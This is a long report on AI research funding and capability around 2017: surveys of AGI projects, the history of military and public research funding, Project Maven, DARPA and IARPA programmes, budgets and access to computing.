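| Companies | 17 | 38 | 45 |
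| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

In the first survey, universities had slightly more projects than companies. The new search added 21 company projects and only one university project, so companies then had almost twice as many as universities.

The most likely reason is where Fitzgerald and colleagues looked. The 2020 edition includes 29 private companies that were not in the first, and 14 of them came from Crunchbase, which lists companies. If the researchers had searched databases of research grants instead, they might have found more university projects. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether companies or universities had more AGI projects in 2017.

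The number of government projects stayed at four when the total rose from 45 to 70, but this is only weak evidence that Baum had found them all. The new search used Crunchbase and GitHub, where government programmes are less likely to appear than the small companies and hobby projects he might have missed.

The change from 2017 to 2020 is easier to interpret than the difference between the two sets of figures for 2017, because the same people applied the same methods to both years. The number of university projects fell from 21 to 15, mainly because the academics who led them moved on or retired. Company projects rose from 38 to 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this might mean that companies had begun to make money from AGI research, but it could equally reflect growing interest in AI generally.

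### One project, one vote

The table gives every project equal weight, though they differed greatly in size. DeepMind counts as one project, and so does Binary Neurons Network, a small, unaffiliated Russian project led by Ilya Shishkin. Some of the smallest projects appeared to be one person's hobby, with less than one full-time worker, while the largest had teams of more than 100.

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects by size, based mainly on the number of full-time staff but also on publications, funding and other signs. "Small" meant roughly five people or fewer, and "large" roughly 50 or more. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 28 were small and four were large. By these definitions, the four large projects had at least about 200 staff in total, and the 28 small ones had at most about 140.

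The new search added 25 projects, of which 15 were small, nine were between small and medium, and one was medium. Including them greatly raises the number of company projects but hardly changes where most of the people and money were. The first survey appears to have found all the large projects and nearly all the medium ones.

The four large AGI projects of 2017 were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two are academic brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Switzerland, and both have government funding. Companies and universities were therefore roughly level among the largest projects, or companies were behind if OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, isn't counted as one. Publicly funded research made up a much larger share of these four projects than of the survey as a whole.

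Staff numbers don't measure influence either. DeepMind and OpenAI produced several of the main advances of 2012 to 2018, and the two brain projects produced none. Fitzgerald and colleagues said they would have preferred to measure each project's ability to build AGI, but public sources rarely contained enough information. They used size as a rough substitute and warned that it could mislead.

### Projects that nobody could see in 2017

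Six of the 70 projects were active in 2017 but had no public presence: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Fitzgerald and colleagues found them by comparing start dates with old copies of websites in the Internet Archive. David Sherwood and Terry Higbee, for instance, founded Cognitive Science & Solutions in 2015, but its website seems to have gone up only in 2018. Some projects may have stayed hidden deliberately while they developed their technology, and others may just have been slow to put up a website.

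Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that there might be about six more hidden projects in 2020. No survey in 2017, however thorough, could have found them.

This figure should not be used to estimate how much secret government research there was, because the method detects only projects that later become known. At least five of the six were companies, and a company usually has to reveal itself eventually because it needs customers, investors and staff. A classified military programme has no such need and could stay hidden indefinitely. The six hidden projects show that the first survey was incomplete even for small companies, but not whether it also missed secret military projects.

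### Government projects and military connections

Three of the four government projects of 2017 were the China Brain Project, the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence and FLOWERS. The first two belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is part of the government but resembles a university in many ways. FLOWERS is French and partly academic. The fourth was probably DSO-CA, at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. DSO-CA was inactive by 2020. If it was the fourth project, none of the four belonged to the US government.

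The definition of an AGI project makes this number smaller. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health and a similar programme at a Japanese ministry, because these did basic science on the brain and were not trying to build AGI. That fits the survey's purpose, but basic science is one of the main things governments fund, so a count that excludes it tends to understate their role.

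Ten of the projects active in 2017 had military connections. Fitzgerald and colleagues name nine of them: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The tenth must have been Cyc. Nine projects had military connections in 2020, and two of those, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, acquired them only after 2017. The other seven must already have had theirs in 2017, and Cyc is the only one of the seven missing from the 2017 list.

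Doug Lenat began building Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge for computers, in 1984. It is now a project of the Texas company Cycorp. Cyc's entry in the survey fits this conclusion, because Cycorp had received a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. The entry marks changes since the first survey, and Cyc's military connection is not among them.

Eight of the ten were at US universities: Carnegie Mellon, Rensselaer, Stanford, Colorado, Memphis, Southern California, Buffalo and Michigan. Cyc was at a company and DSO-CA at a defence agency. Most of the military connections were research grants from funders such as DARPA or the Office of Naval Research. The Office of Naval Research had supported ACT-R, a theory of human thinking at Carnegie Mellon that researchers can also run as a computer simulation. Soar, at Michigan, was closer to military use. Its affiliated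 company, SoarTech, advertises military applications, which Fitzgerald and colleagues judged to be mostly tactical improvements on what armed forces could already do.

Only ten of the 70 projects (14%) had military connections, but eight of the 20 university projects in the first survey did (40%), so an academic project was not necessarily a civilian one. None of the ten produced any of the main advances of 2012 to 2018. The poker program Libratus, which had Army money, is not in the survey, presumably because it was not an attempt at AGI.

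Fitzgerald and colleagues also compared the projects' stated goals. Eight of the nine projects with military connections in 2020 stated intellectual goals, such as understanding the mind, and six of these eight were at universities. University projects without military connections often stated the same goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their host institutions set the goals, not the militaries. This is plausible, but statements on a website are not strong evidence. A military funder can influence a field by choosing which projects to support, without changing anyone's stated goals.

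Ten is also a minimum. The researchers looked for military connections by searching websites and reading the acknowledgments in recent papers. They recorded "no" only when they had a definite reason, such as an ethics policy that rejects military work or funding rules that restrict a project to civilian purposes. Two projects met that standard in 2017. The researchers recorded the other 58 as "unspecified" because they could not tell. Many of the 58 probably had no military connection, but the survey did not show that all 60 projects outside the ten were civilian.

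The survey may have missed some military connections, but it also counted trivial ones, because its broad definition covers even grants for work unrelated to AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large military programme to build AGI in public sources, but acknowledged that a secret one could exist.

### Why papers and large models give different answers

Universities employ many researchers, and publishing is part of their job. Most papers cost little beyond salaries and a moderate amount of computing, so thousands of organisations can contribute, and it is hard for any one company to produce a large share of the total. Companies can also keep results private, which lowers their share further.

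Whether a model ranks among the ten largest depends mainly on its developer's ability to pay for computing, and a university can't make up for a lack of processors by having more researchers. In Canada, academic demand for graphics processors on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. By 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

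Counts of papers show how widely research is spread, while counts of the largest models show who can afford the most expensive part of it. The difference mattered less in 2017 than a few years later, because a university with very little of the world's computing power could still produce one of the main advances, as the University of Alberta did with DeepStack. Once the best results began to depend on model size, having the most researchers was no longer enough to stay at the frontier.

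## How much did this work owe to earlier public and military funding?

The grants and salaries behind the main advances of 2012 to 2018 paid for only the last few years of work on each. AlexNet combined a type of network, a training method and a collection of photographs that all existed before work on it began. Earlier funders therefore deserve some credit, and their share depends on how far back one looks. Two US government bodies disagreed about this in the 1960s, when they tried to work out what basic research had contributed to missiles, video recorders and the contraceptive pill.

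### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the Pentagon's head of research ordered a study of whether its spending on science and technology had paid off. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft. For each system, a team looked for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked, then traced each item back to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months per system and ignored everything before the end of the Second World War. They documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

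In the years when most of these events occurred, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally useful to weapons designers, the $6 billion would have produced nearly 40% of the new knowledge they used, matching its share of the total, but it produced about 5%. The department paid directly for more than 85% of the events, and defence companies that depended on its contracts paid for another 9%. The comparison makes the department look somewhat better than it should, because much of the other spending was never meant to improve weapons.

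Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, and his colleagues reported that nearly 95% of the 710 events began with a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from "undirected" science, meaning basic research with no particular use in view.

The method made a low figure likely because comparing a weapon with its predecessor leaves out everything the two have in common, including most of the physics. *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article by Sherwin and Isenson in the journal *Science*, reported that only 10% of the innovations behind the newer systems existed when engineers designed the older ones. The method also counted each event once, so the transistor had no more weight than a minor improvement to a fuse.

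The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research at US universities, had an obvious interest in a different answer, and it commissioned a study from a research institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES, covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique that traps molecules in frozen gas. The researchers concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, done without regard to its application.

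TRACES had no cut-off date, and some of its events go back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Some 70% of that research was complete 20 years beforehand, so a 20-year window would have missed most of it. But the two studies differed in other ways too. TRACES covered civilian inventions and followed each only until it first appeared, whereas the Pentagon's teams studied improved versions of existing weapons. Each TRACES team also decided for itself which research counted as nonmission.

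The two studies' results conflict less than the two agencies' interests did. Sherwin and his colleagues wrote that their figures did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The final Hindsight report says that people who knew no wave mechanics would have been unlikely to invent the transistor. Recent, targeted work explains most of the difference between one missile and the next, but building any missile with electronic guidance also required much older science. Neither study could show what would have happened without the money, and both started from successes, so they left out research that led nowhere.

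For AlexNet, a 20-year window starts in 1992. It includes the training photographs, the software for programming graphics chips and a Canadian research programme on neural networks, but excludes the 1986 paper that made the training method widely known. A 50-year window starts in 1962, when the Pentagon began to fund AI on a large scale.

### Military money for AI, 1956 to the 1990s

AI began outside government. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, traces it to Bell Laboratories, IBM and a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500. But the armed forces were involved almost immediately. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. IBM lost interest, and an internal report in about 1960 argued against broad support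 for AI. In 1962 DARPA, then called ARPA, opened an information processing office, which turned a few small projects into a large field.

J.C.R. Licklider, an early head of that office, justified the spending by saying that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, but he and his successors gave researchers a lot of freedom. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a project on shared computers put about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, with few specific objectives. For the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers there, at Carnegie Mellon and at Stanford felt essentially no pressure to produce immediate applications.

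That freedom shrank after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Department of Defense to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical review of AI for a UK research council, which led the Pentagon to review its own programme. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and towards research with a stated mission.

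Military funding returned on a much larger scale in 1983, when DARPA's Strategic Computing Program began with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The program was meant to produce an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and most of the increase was for applied work. The contractors had trouble meeting the milestones, and interest moved to other kinds of computing. DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

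Speech recognition is the clearest case of military money funding a specific goal that was later achieved. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on systems that could understand continuous speech. One Carnegie Mellon system may have exceeded the targets, but people disagreed about how to test it, and DARPA cancelled the follow-on programme. Two students there, James and Janet Baker, had treated speech as a statistical problem, while most of their colleagues gave the computer rules and context. The Bakers took their approach to IBM, then to a subsidiary of Exxon, and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems, which won DARPA contracts from 1986 and sold a successful dictation program in 1997. Their approach survived DARPA's cancellation and Exxon's decision to give up on speech because they could always find another source of funding.

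Little of this history leads directly to AlexNet. Much of the early money went to programs that reasoned with symbols and hand-written rules, and the commercial successes of the 1980s were "expert systems" of that kind. DARPA contributed less directly by building up computer science departments and training the people who staffed others. According to the National Research Council, the federal government provided the vast majority of university research funds in computing. The council's history of AI relies partly on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, several of which had depended on DARPA money, so it may be too favourable to the agency.

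The Navy was the more important military funder of neural networks themselves. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that could learn. In their 1986 paper on backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network to correct its weights, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding. The foundation's wealth came from the sale of a company that had grown out of RAND, the Air Force's think tank, so defence money supported the paper through both funders.

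The Navy's share came from a programme on personnel and training, which suggests that the Navy was interested in how people learn. It was not trying to build image classifiers. The funding helped an unfashionable idea survive, although the idea might have survived without it, because Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in Finland in 1970.

### Canada pays for the unfashionable years

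Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987. He has said he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then paid for most AI research in the United States. He told CIFAR, the Canadian research institute, that he also came partly because it offered him a fellowship. CIFAR gets much of its money from the federal and provincial governments but has always had private donors too, including the Rockefeller Foundation from 1983. Its first programme, on AI and robotics, began that year.

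In the early 2000s most AI researchers had moved on to other methods. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a new programme, which CIFAR accepted in 2004 and Hinton led for ten years. According to CIFAR (2024), they wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets visual information, and to use the answer to build machines that learn in similar ways. Yann LeCun was another early member, and the three later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

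Of the public funding covered here, the money for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) programme that began in 2004 came closest to targeting deep learning. Eight years later, the programme's leader, Geoffrey Hinton, and two of his students built AlexNet. Even in this case, the researchers chose the goal and CIFAR agreed to it.

CIFAR's account of its own success deserves some caution, because its programme mainly brought scattered researchers together, while universities and research councils paid most of their salaries and laboratory costs. LeCun had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, but he developed his convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, largely at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. A private company therefore supported an essential part of the method before CIFAR's programme existed.

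### Data, chips and cars

Deep learning also needed training data, and governments had paid for some of the best-known datasets. In the early 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected handwriting from Census Bureau employees and high-school students to test machines that read forms. LeCun and two colleagues rearranged the samples into MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits that thousands of researchers have since used to test new networks. The institute wanted machines that could read handwriting and got them, but it had no stake in which method succeeded.

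WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and records, for example, that a terrier is a kind of dog. The psychologist George Miller began it at Princeton in 1985 with money from the Office of Naval Research, and DARPA and the National Science Foundation supported it later. When Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet, they used WordNet's nouns as their list of categories, then paid people online to check which photographs belonged in each. Miller's funders could not have foreseen this use. The list saved Li's team much work, but checking millions of photographs was the harder job, and another list might have worked too.

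DARPA's hardware funding was closer to the eventual use in AI. Early researchers who wanted to use graphics chips for other calculations had to write them as drawing tasks. At Stanford, Ian Buck and his colleagues created a language called Brook that removed much of this difficulty. DARPA and chip makers including Nvidia helped pay for it. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the work on CUDA, the software Krizhevsky used to program AlexNet's two processors. DARPA was funding general-purpose computing, and neural networks turned out to be an excellent use for it. Nvidia had commercial reasons to continue the work, so it might well have developed CUDA without DARPA, though perhaps later.

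Self-driving cars had the most specific target. Congress had set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015, which the Army missed by a long way. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert, but no vehicle got further than about seven miles. Five finished a 132-mile course the next year, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. Google hired Thrun and began its own self-driving project in 2009.

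These races were the most precisely targeted programme in this history and led fairly directly to a new industry, but they had little to do with AlexNet or the other deep learning work that followed. The winning vehicles relied on laser scanners, maps and older statistical methods. DARPA had paid for a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, but the desert racers were not based on it.

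### What military grant calls ask for

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of more recent funding, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) question whether "basic" military research is ever as detached from military ends as the Navy's support for backpropagation looks 40 years later. They started with 46,175 US government grant calls from late 2007 to late 2023 and kept only the PDF files from Department of Defense calls, which left 7,187 documents. They used software to search the documents, sort them by topic and find calls that recur each year. They then closely read documents from three basic research programmes and from a set of DARPA calls that mention AI.

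Widder and colleagues found that funding calls for basic research repeatedly direct applicants towards military uses. A 2024 call for university fellowships defines basic research as work without specific applications in mind, but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call to historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help to aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about how their work is used, and that applicants learn to think about problems as the military does.

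They also noticed a pattern in the funding calls, which they label "one small problem". The funder praises a method, names one weakness that matters on the battlefield, and offers money to fix it. In a 2021 call, for instance, the funder noted the dramatic success of reinforcement learning at chess and Go but doubted that it suited problems of practical interest.

There is good evidence of what funders say they want, but weak evidence of what they get. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a call for proposals is not an award, and they describe their reading as indicative, not as a survey of all the documents. They don't report how typical the passages they quote are. An applicant can add a paragraph on military relevance and then do the research she had already planned, which would fit the finding that AGI projects with military grants had much the same goals as those without. To show how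 often this happens, researchers would have to compare proposals, awards and finished papers.

Some examples suggest that the military was following the researchers. Widder and colleagues observe that fashionable methods appear in the calls after becoming prominent in universities, though they describe the influence as mutual. They say the methods appear in the calls quickly, but their example for generative adversarial networks is a 2024 call, ten years after the method was introduced.

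In several of the funding calls from 2017 and 2018, Pentagon officials criticised deep learning, in one case for its "crippling fragility", and some of the calls barred applicants from using it. DARPA had started a programme named Deep Learning in 2009, and a Pentagon team was using commercial image recognition in combat by the end of 2017, so Widder and colleagues go too far in concluding that the military considered the method wholly unsuitable until about 2020. But some of the Pentagon's basic research managers plainly weren't pushing the field towards the method that was transforming it.

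### The state as innovator

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has made the best-known general case for giving governments more credit. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that agencies such as DARPA take early risks that private investors avoid and choose the direction in which whole technologies develop, rather than only filling gaps that markets leave. Her main example is the iPhone, whose internet connection, satellite positioning, touch screen and voice assistant she traced to public money. Since companies kept most of the profit, she proposed that the public should get a return through shares, royalties or loans that successful firms repay.

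People in AI have made similar claims. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Waltz wrote that products such as credit card fraud detection and telephone systems that understand speech "would not exist today" without decades of federal support. He was a vice president at NEC's corporate research institute, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the government. But a list of grants that came before a product cannot prove that the product would not exist without them.

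Alberto Mingardi objected in a 2015 critique, and again with Deirdre McCloskey in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), that Mazzucato credits governments with results they never intended. A military that pays for a communications network, for example, is not trying to invent the smartphone. They also argued that entrepreneurs find out what customers will buy, which a grant does not do. Mazzucato's method has the same weakness as Hindsight and TRACES. It starts from a successful product and works backwards, which hides the failures and whatever else the money could have bought.

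The critics are mostly right about the direction of deep learning. Neither the Navy nor DARPA steered neural networks towards what they became, and DARPA often missed the firm targets it set, as in Strategic Computing. Mazzucato has a stronger case on risk. IBM lost interest in AI within a few years, and Exxon left speech recognition after less than three years with the Bakers. Public funders also dropped ideas, but there were several of them, so researchers could find support from another agency or in another country. The final Hindsight report reached a similar view about weapons. It found that important scientific work in the cases it sampled came from people who had broken with their peers and found new funding, and it recommended several sources of money for every field.

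### A share in the origin, few rights over the product

Past funding gives a state little control over what others build with the results. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, US universities and companies can own inventions they make with federal grants. The government keeps a free licence to use such an invention and, in narrow circumstances, can make the owner license it to others, though no agency had done so by 2017. These rights apply only to patented inventions. Once backpropagation, MNIST and WordNet were published, anyone could use them, including foreign companies and governments.

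Companies owned most of the intellectual property in AI. The National Research Council found that private firms held the vast majority of US patents related to AI, with IBM (297) and Hitachi (192) holding the most for 1976 to 1997. Nvidia owned CUDA, regardless of what DARPA had contributed to Brook. Taxes on profits give governments some return, but not necessarily the government that paid for the research, since much of Canada's investment in neural networks ended up earning money for American companies.

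A funder has more influence while a grant is running, because it can threaten to stop paying. DARPA used that influence in the 1970s when it moved money out of robotics, which hurt the laboratories that had specialised in robots. The threat works only on people who still need the money. The US Navy and Canadian taxpayers had both supported parts of Hinton's career before Google hired him in 2013, but neither had any claim on the work he did there.

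## What were US military programmes doing, and why were they not ahead?

By 2017 the US military and intelligence agencies had been funding AI research for six decades, and they still funded a lot of it. The CIA alone had 137 AI projects in development, according to the Congressional Research Service. But hardly any of the publicly known programmes aimed to build the world's most capable AI system. Most adapted methods from companies and universities to military data, or paid researchers to fix weaknesses in those methods.

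### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work wrote in a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, that the Department of Defense had taken "tentative steps" in AI and now had to move much faster. He set up a team to apply machine learning, starting with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS).

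The drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. According to AIwire (2017), Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who led the project, said that analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, much as photographic interpreters had done in the Second World War. Maven's software was meant to find and label objects in the video and alert the analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the software would begin with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually be able to do two or three times as much work.

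Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". This accurately described the software, but its output could still help people select targets. Congressional Research Service analysts described the aim as identifying hostile activity for targeting.

Maven moved fast for a military project. It began with six people, and by December its tools were in use against ISIS. The tools went to 10 sites at first, with 30 planned by mid-2018. Greg Allen, who had co-written the Belfer Center study, called this a "frankly incredible success" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noting that most defence purchases take years or even decades to reach the battlefield. The software's accuracy was less impressive. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow.

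The team built on existing image recognition rather than trying to invent a new kind. Cukor called the computer vision already on the market "frankly … stunning", and credited four American universities and $36 billion of commercial investment in the previous year. He said the team could put a working system together only with commercial partners. Google was one of them until employee protests led it to withdraw.

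### DARPA and IARPA

DARPA was funding research that was further from battlefield use. Its Explainable AI programme began in 2017 with about a dozen teams, most of them led by universities. A deep network does not give reasons for its answers, so an analyst cannot easily tell whether it recognised a tank or only the kind of field where tanks appeared in its training pictures.

One method that came out of the programme was RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko of Boston University published in 2018. It hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and records how confident the network remains in its answer. Each point p in the picture then gets a score:

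importance(p) = average confidence over the trials in which p was visible

If the network's confidence drops whenever the tank is hidden, the points on the tank score highly. If the points on the field score highly instead, the network is relying on the background rather than the tank. The method works without access to the network's weights, which is useful to a buyer of commercial software.

In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The research was worthwhile, but it made other people's networks easier to use rather than more capable.

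DARPA announced another programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, in March 2017. It dealt with the tendency of a network to forget an old task when it learns a new one, because training changes weights that the old task depended on. Researchers at DeepMind published a partial remedy in a scientific journal that same month. They added a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

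Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly the old weights are protected. Training can still change unimportant weights with little penalty, but changing an important one adds a large penalty. So DARPA had picked a real problem, but a company had published a result on it before DARPA's researchers started. Later work under the programme included a robotic limb at the University of Southern California, driven by artificial tendons, that learned to make walking movements after about five minutes of moving at random.

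IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence, made a larger investment in MICrONS, a programme of about $100 million that began in 2016. Teams led by Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Baylor College of Medicine were to map the neurons and connections in a cubic millimetre of rodent brain and use what they found to design better learning algorithms. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. They cover a piece of mouse visual cortex with more than 200,000 cells and some 523 million connections, and include recordings of the activity of about 75,000 neurons. Neuroscientists had never had data like this, but the programme has had much less effect on AI, and today's leading language models don't obviously draw on it.

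Military money did help set the state of the art in automated hacking. In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computers, without human help, had to find and repair flaws in their own software while attacking one another's. The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon. Mayhem worked mostly by exploring the possible paths through a program, not by deep learning. It then came last in a contest against teams of human hackers. Even so, it had no obvious commercial rival in 2016, and DARPA's competition had prompted its development.

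### What advisers and critics thought

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, had studied the gap with industry before Maven existed. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that global markets were delivering useful systems "at a much more rapid pace" than the Pentagon. The military had bought many unmanned vehicles, but people operated the vast majority by remote control, and progress towards autonomy had been slow.

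The board finished gathering information in August 2015, so it reached this view before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Its evidence was mostly about uses of AI, such as Amazon's warehouse robots and software that spots credit card fraud. That evidence is therefore a better guide to how quickly organisations adopted the technology than to who invented it.

JASON, a group of academic scientists that advises the US government, wrote in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017): "Increasingly, cutting-edge AI research can be performed only by large organizations". JASON's reason was that such research needed big labelled data sets and large numbers of graphics processors. The Pentagon is one of the largest organisations in the world, but many of its researchers seem to have lacked both, since JASON recommended that it label its own data and give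 them central access to processors.

JASON thought that the military had good reason to be more cautious than an internet company. It described an experiment in which a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then changed each pixel slightly to push the network's answer towards a gibbon. People could see no difference, but the network now classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A photo-sharing website can tolerate occasional mistakes like this, but an enemy may try to cause them in a weapon. JASON wrote that a system that meets 80% of a need is sometimes good enough to sell, but that many defence uses also require the other 20%.

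Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher at Duke University and former Navy fighter pilot, called progress on military autonomy "slow and incremental at best" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. She said it was far behind commercial work on drones and driverless cars, and she expected the gap to grow as the best engineers left for better-funded industries. She worried most that defence companies would field autonomous weapons without the expertise to test them properly. Ivers (2017), in *Who will have the AI edge?*, took her argument to mean that companies such as Google and Facebook could outpace militaries in AI.

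The difference Cummings described arose partly because driving is a harder problem for AI than flying. She explained that a drone can find its way with maps, satellite positioning and radar because there is little in the sky to hit. A driverless car has to predict what every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian will do in the next few seconds, so carmakers needed, and built, better AI than drone makers did.

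Her view of deep learning, which she considered evolutionary rather than revolutionary, was also out of date. She cited an accuracy of 60–70% for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, but Microsoft's ResNet had already exceeded that in 2015. Her paper is more convincing on engineers and budgets than on the state of the technology.

### Money

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to an October 2016 White House report. That total covers every agency, including civilian ones such as the National Science Foundation. The usual figure for company spending in 2016 is $20 billion to $30 billion, which would be roughly 18 to 27 times as much.

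That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in research. A June 2017 report by the consulting firm McKinsey gives the same range for companies, but its figure includes the Chinese company Baidu and counts the cost of putting AI into products and buying start-ups. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $14 billion on all research and development in 2016, and Microsoft spent about $12 billion, but AI research can only have been part of those sums. The government's total is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found the Army's AI money spread across budget lines with names such as "Ground Robotics".

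A fairer comparison is with the organisations that made the advances. In 2017, DeepMind's expenses were more than $400 million and OpenAI spent roughly $30 million. Their combined spending was less than half of what the government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015, yet they produced four of the 11 main advances of 2012 to 2018. DeepMind's accounts may not show the full cost of the Google computers it used, but the government could clearly have afforded a laboratory of that size. Instead, it divided its money among many agencies, which divided it among many grants and contracts, while DeepMind brought several hundred people together in one laboratory and let them work on a few problems for years.

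The government held back partly on purpose. For the 2019 budget, White House officials told the Pentagon to look for research that the private sector could do more efficiently, and to consider changing or ending its own programmes in those areas. Some national security experts agreed that repeating commercial work would waste public money, since companies were already taking products 90% of the way to military use. Others disagreed. One witness told a Senate committee in 2017 that federal funding for AI research had stayed fairly flat while the field became far more important, and Shanahan said money was a barrier to further progress.

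The Pentagon's AI budget grew later. The figures from 2020 onwards are what it requested from Congress, and it may have received different amounts.

| Fiscal year | Department of Defense | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Just over $600 million | Unclassified AI spending |
| 2020 | $927 million | AI and machine learning |
| 2021 | $841 million | AI |
| 2022 | $874 million | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
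| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems, including the vehicles |

The jump in 2026 comes mostly from a change in what the department counted, since an autonomous aircraft costs far more than the software that flies it. DARPA also announced in September 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years. None of this money has put a military laboratory ahead of the leading companies, whose spending grew much faster.

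### Compute

Expensive hardware is a popular explanation for companies' lead. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tested it with 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated the 2012 ImageNet contest as a surprise that suddenly made graphics processors valuable for AI. They estimated how AI conferences would have developed without deep learning by using conferences in other parts of computer science, which it had barely affected.

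Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of these differences to a "compute divide", because the large firms wrote more about deep learning than the universities did.

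But the top universities gained nearly as much as the firms, although they too were short of processors. Ahmed and Wahed found that firms mainly collaborated with elite universities, which would have given some academics access to company hardware. Good students and famous professors probably helped as well. The study also compares companies only with universities, so it gives no direct evidence about the military.

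The price of processors can't have held the Pentagon back in 2017. The transformer and AlphaGo's networks were each trained on 50 or fewer. Since 2012 the Department of Energy had owned a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with 18,688 graphics processors, though scientists used it mainly for simulations. Training AlphaGo Zero was more expensive. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million, compared with an annual budget of $90 million for Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world. The real cost was probably lower, because the estimate assumes that DeepMind paid the public rental price for Google's chips, but even $35 million would have been a small sum for the Pentagon.

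Getting processors to the people who needed them was harder. In mid-2017 Cukor said the department was still making a major effort to buy computing power, including graphics processors for training. A researcher at Google could use machines the company already owned.

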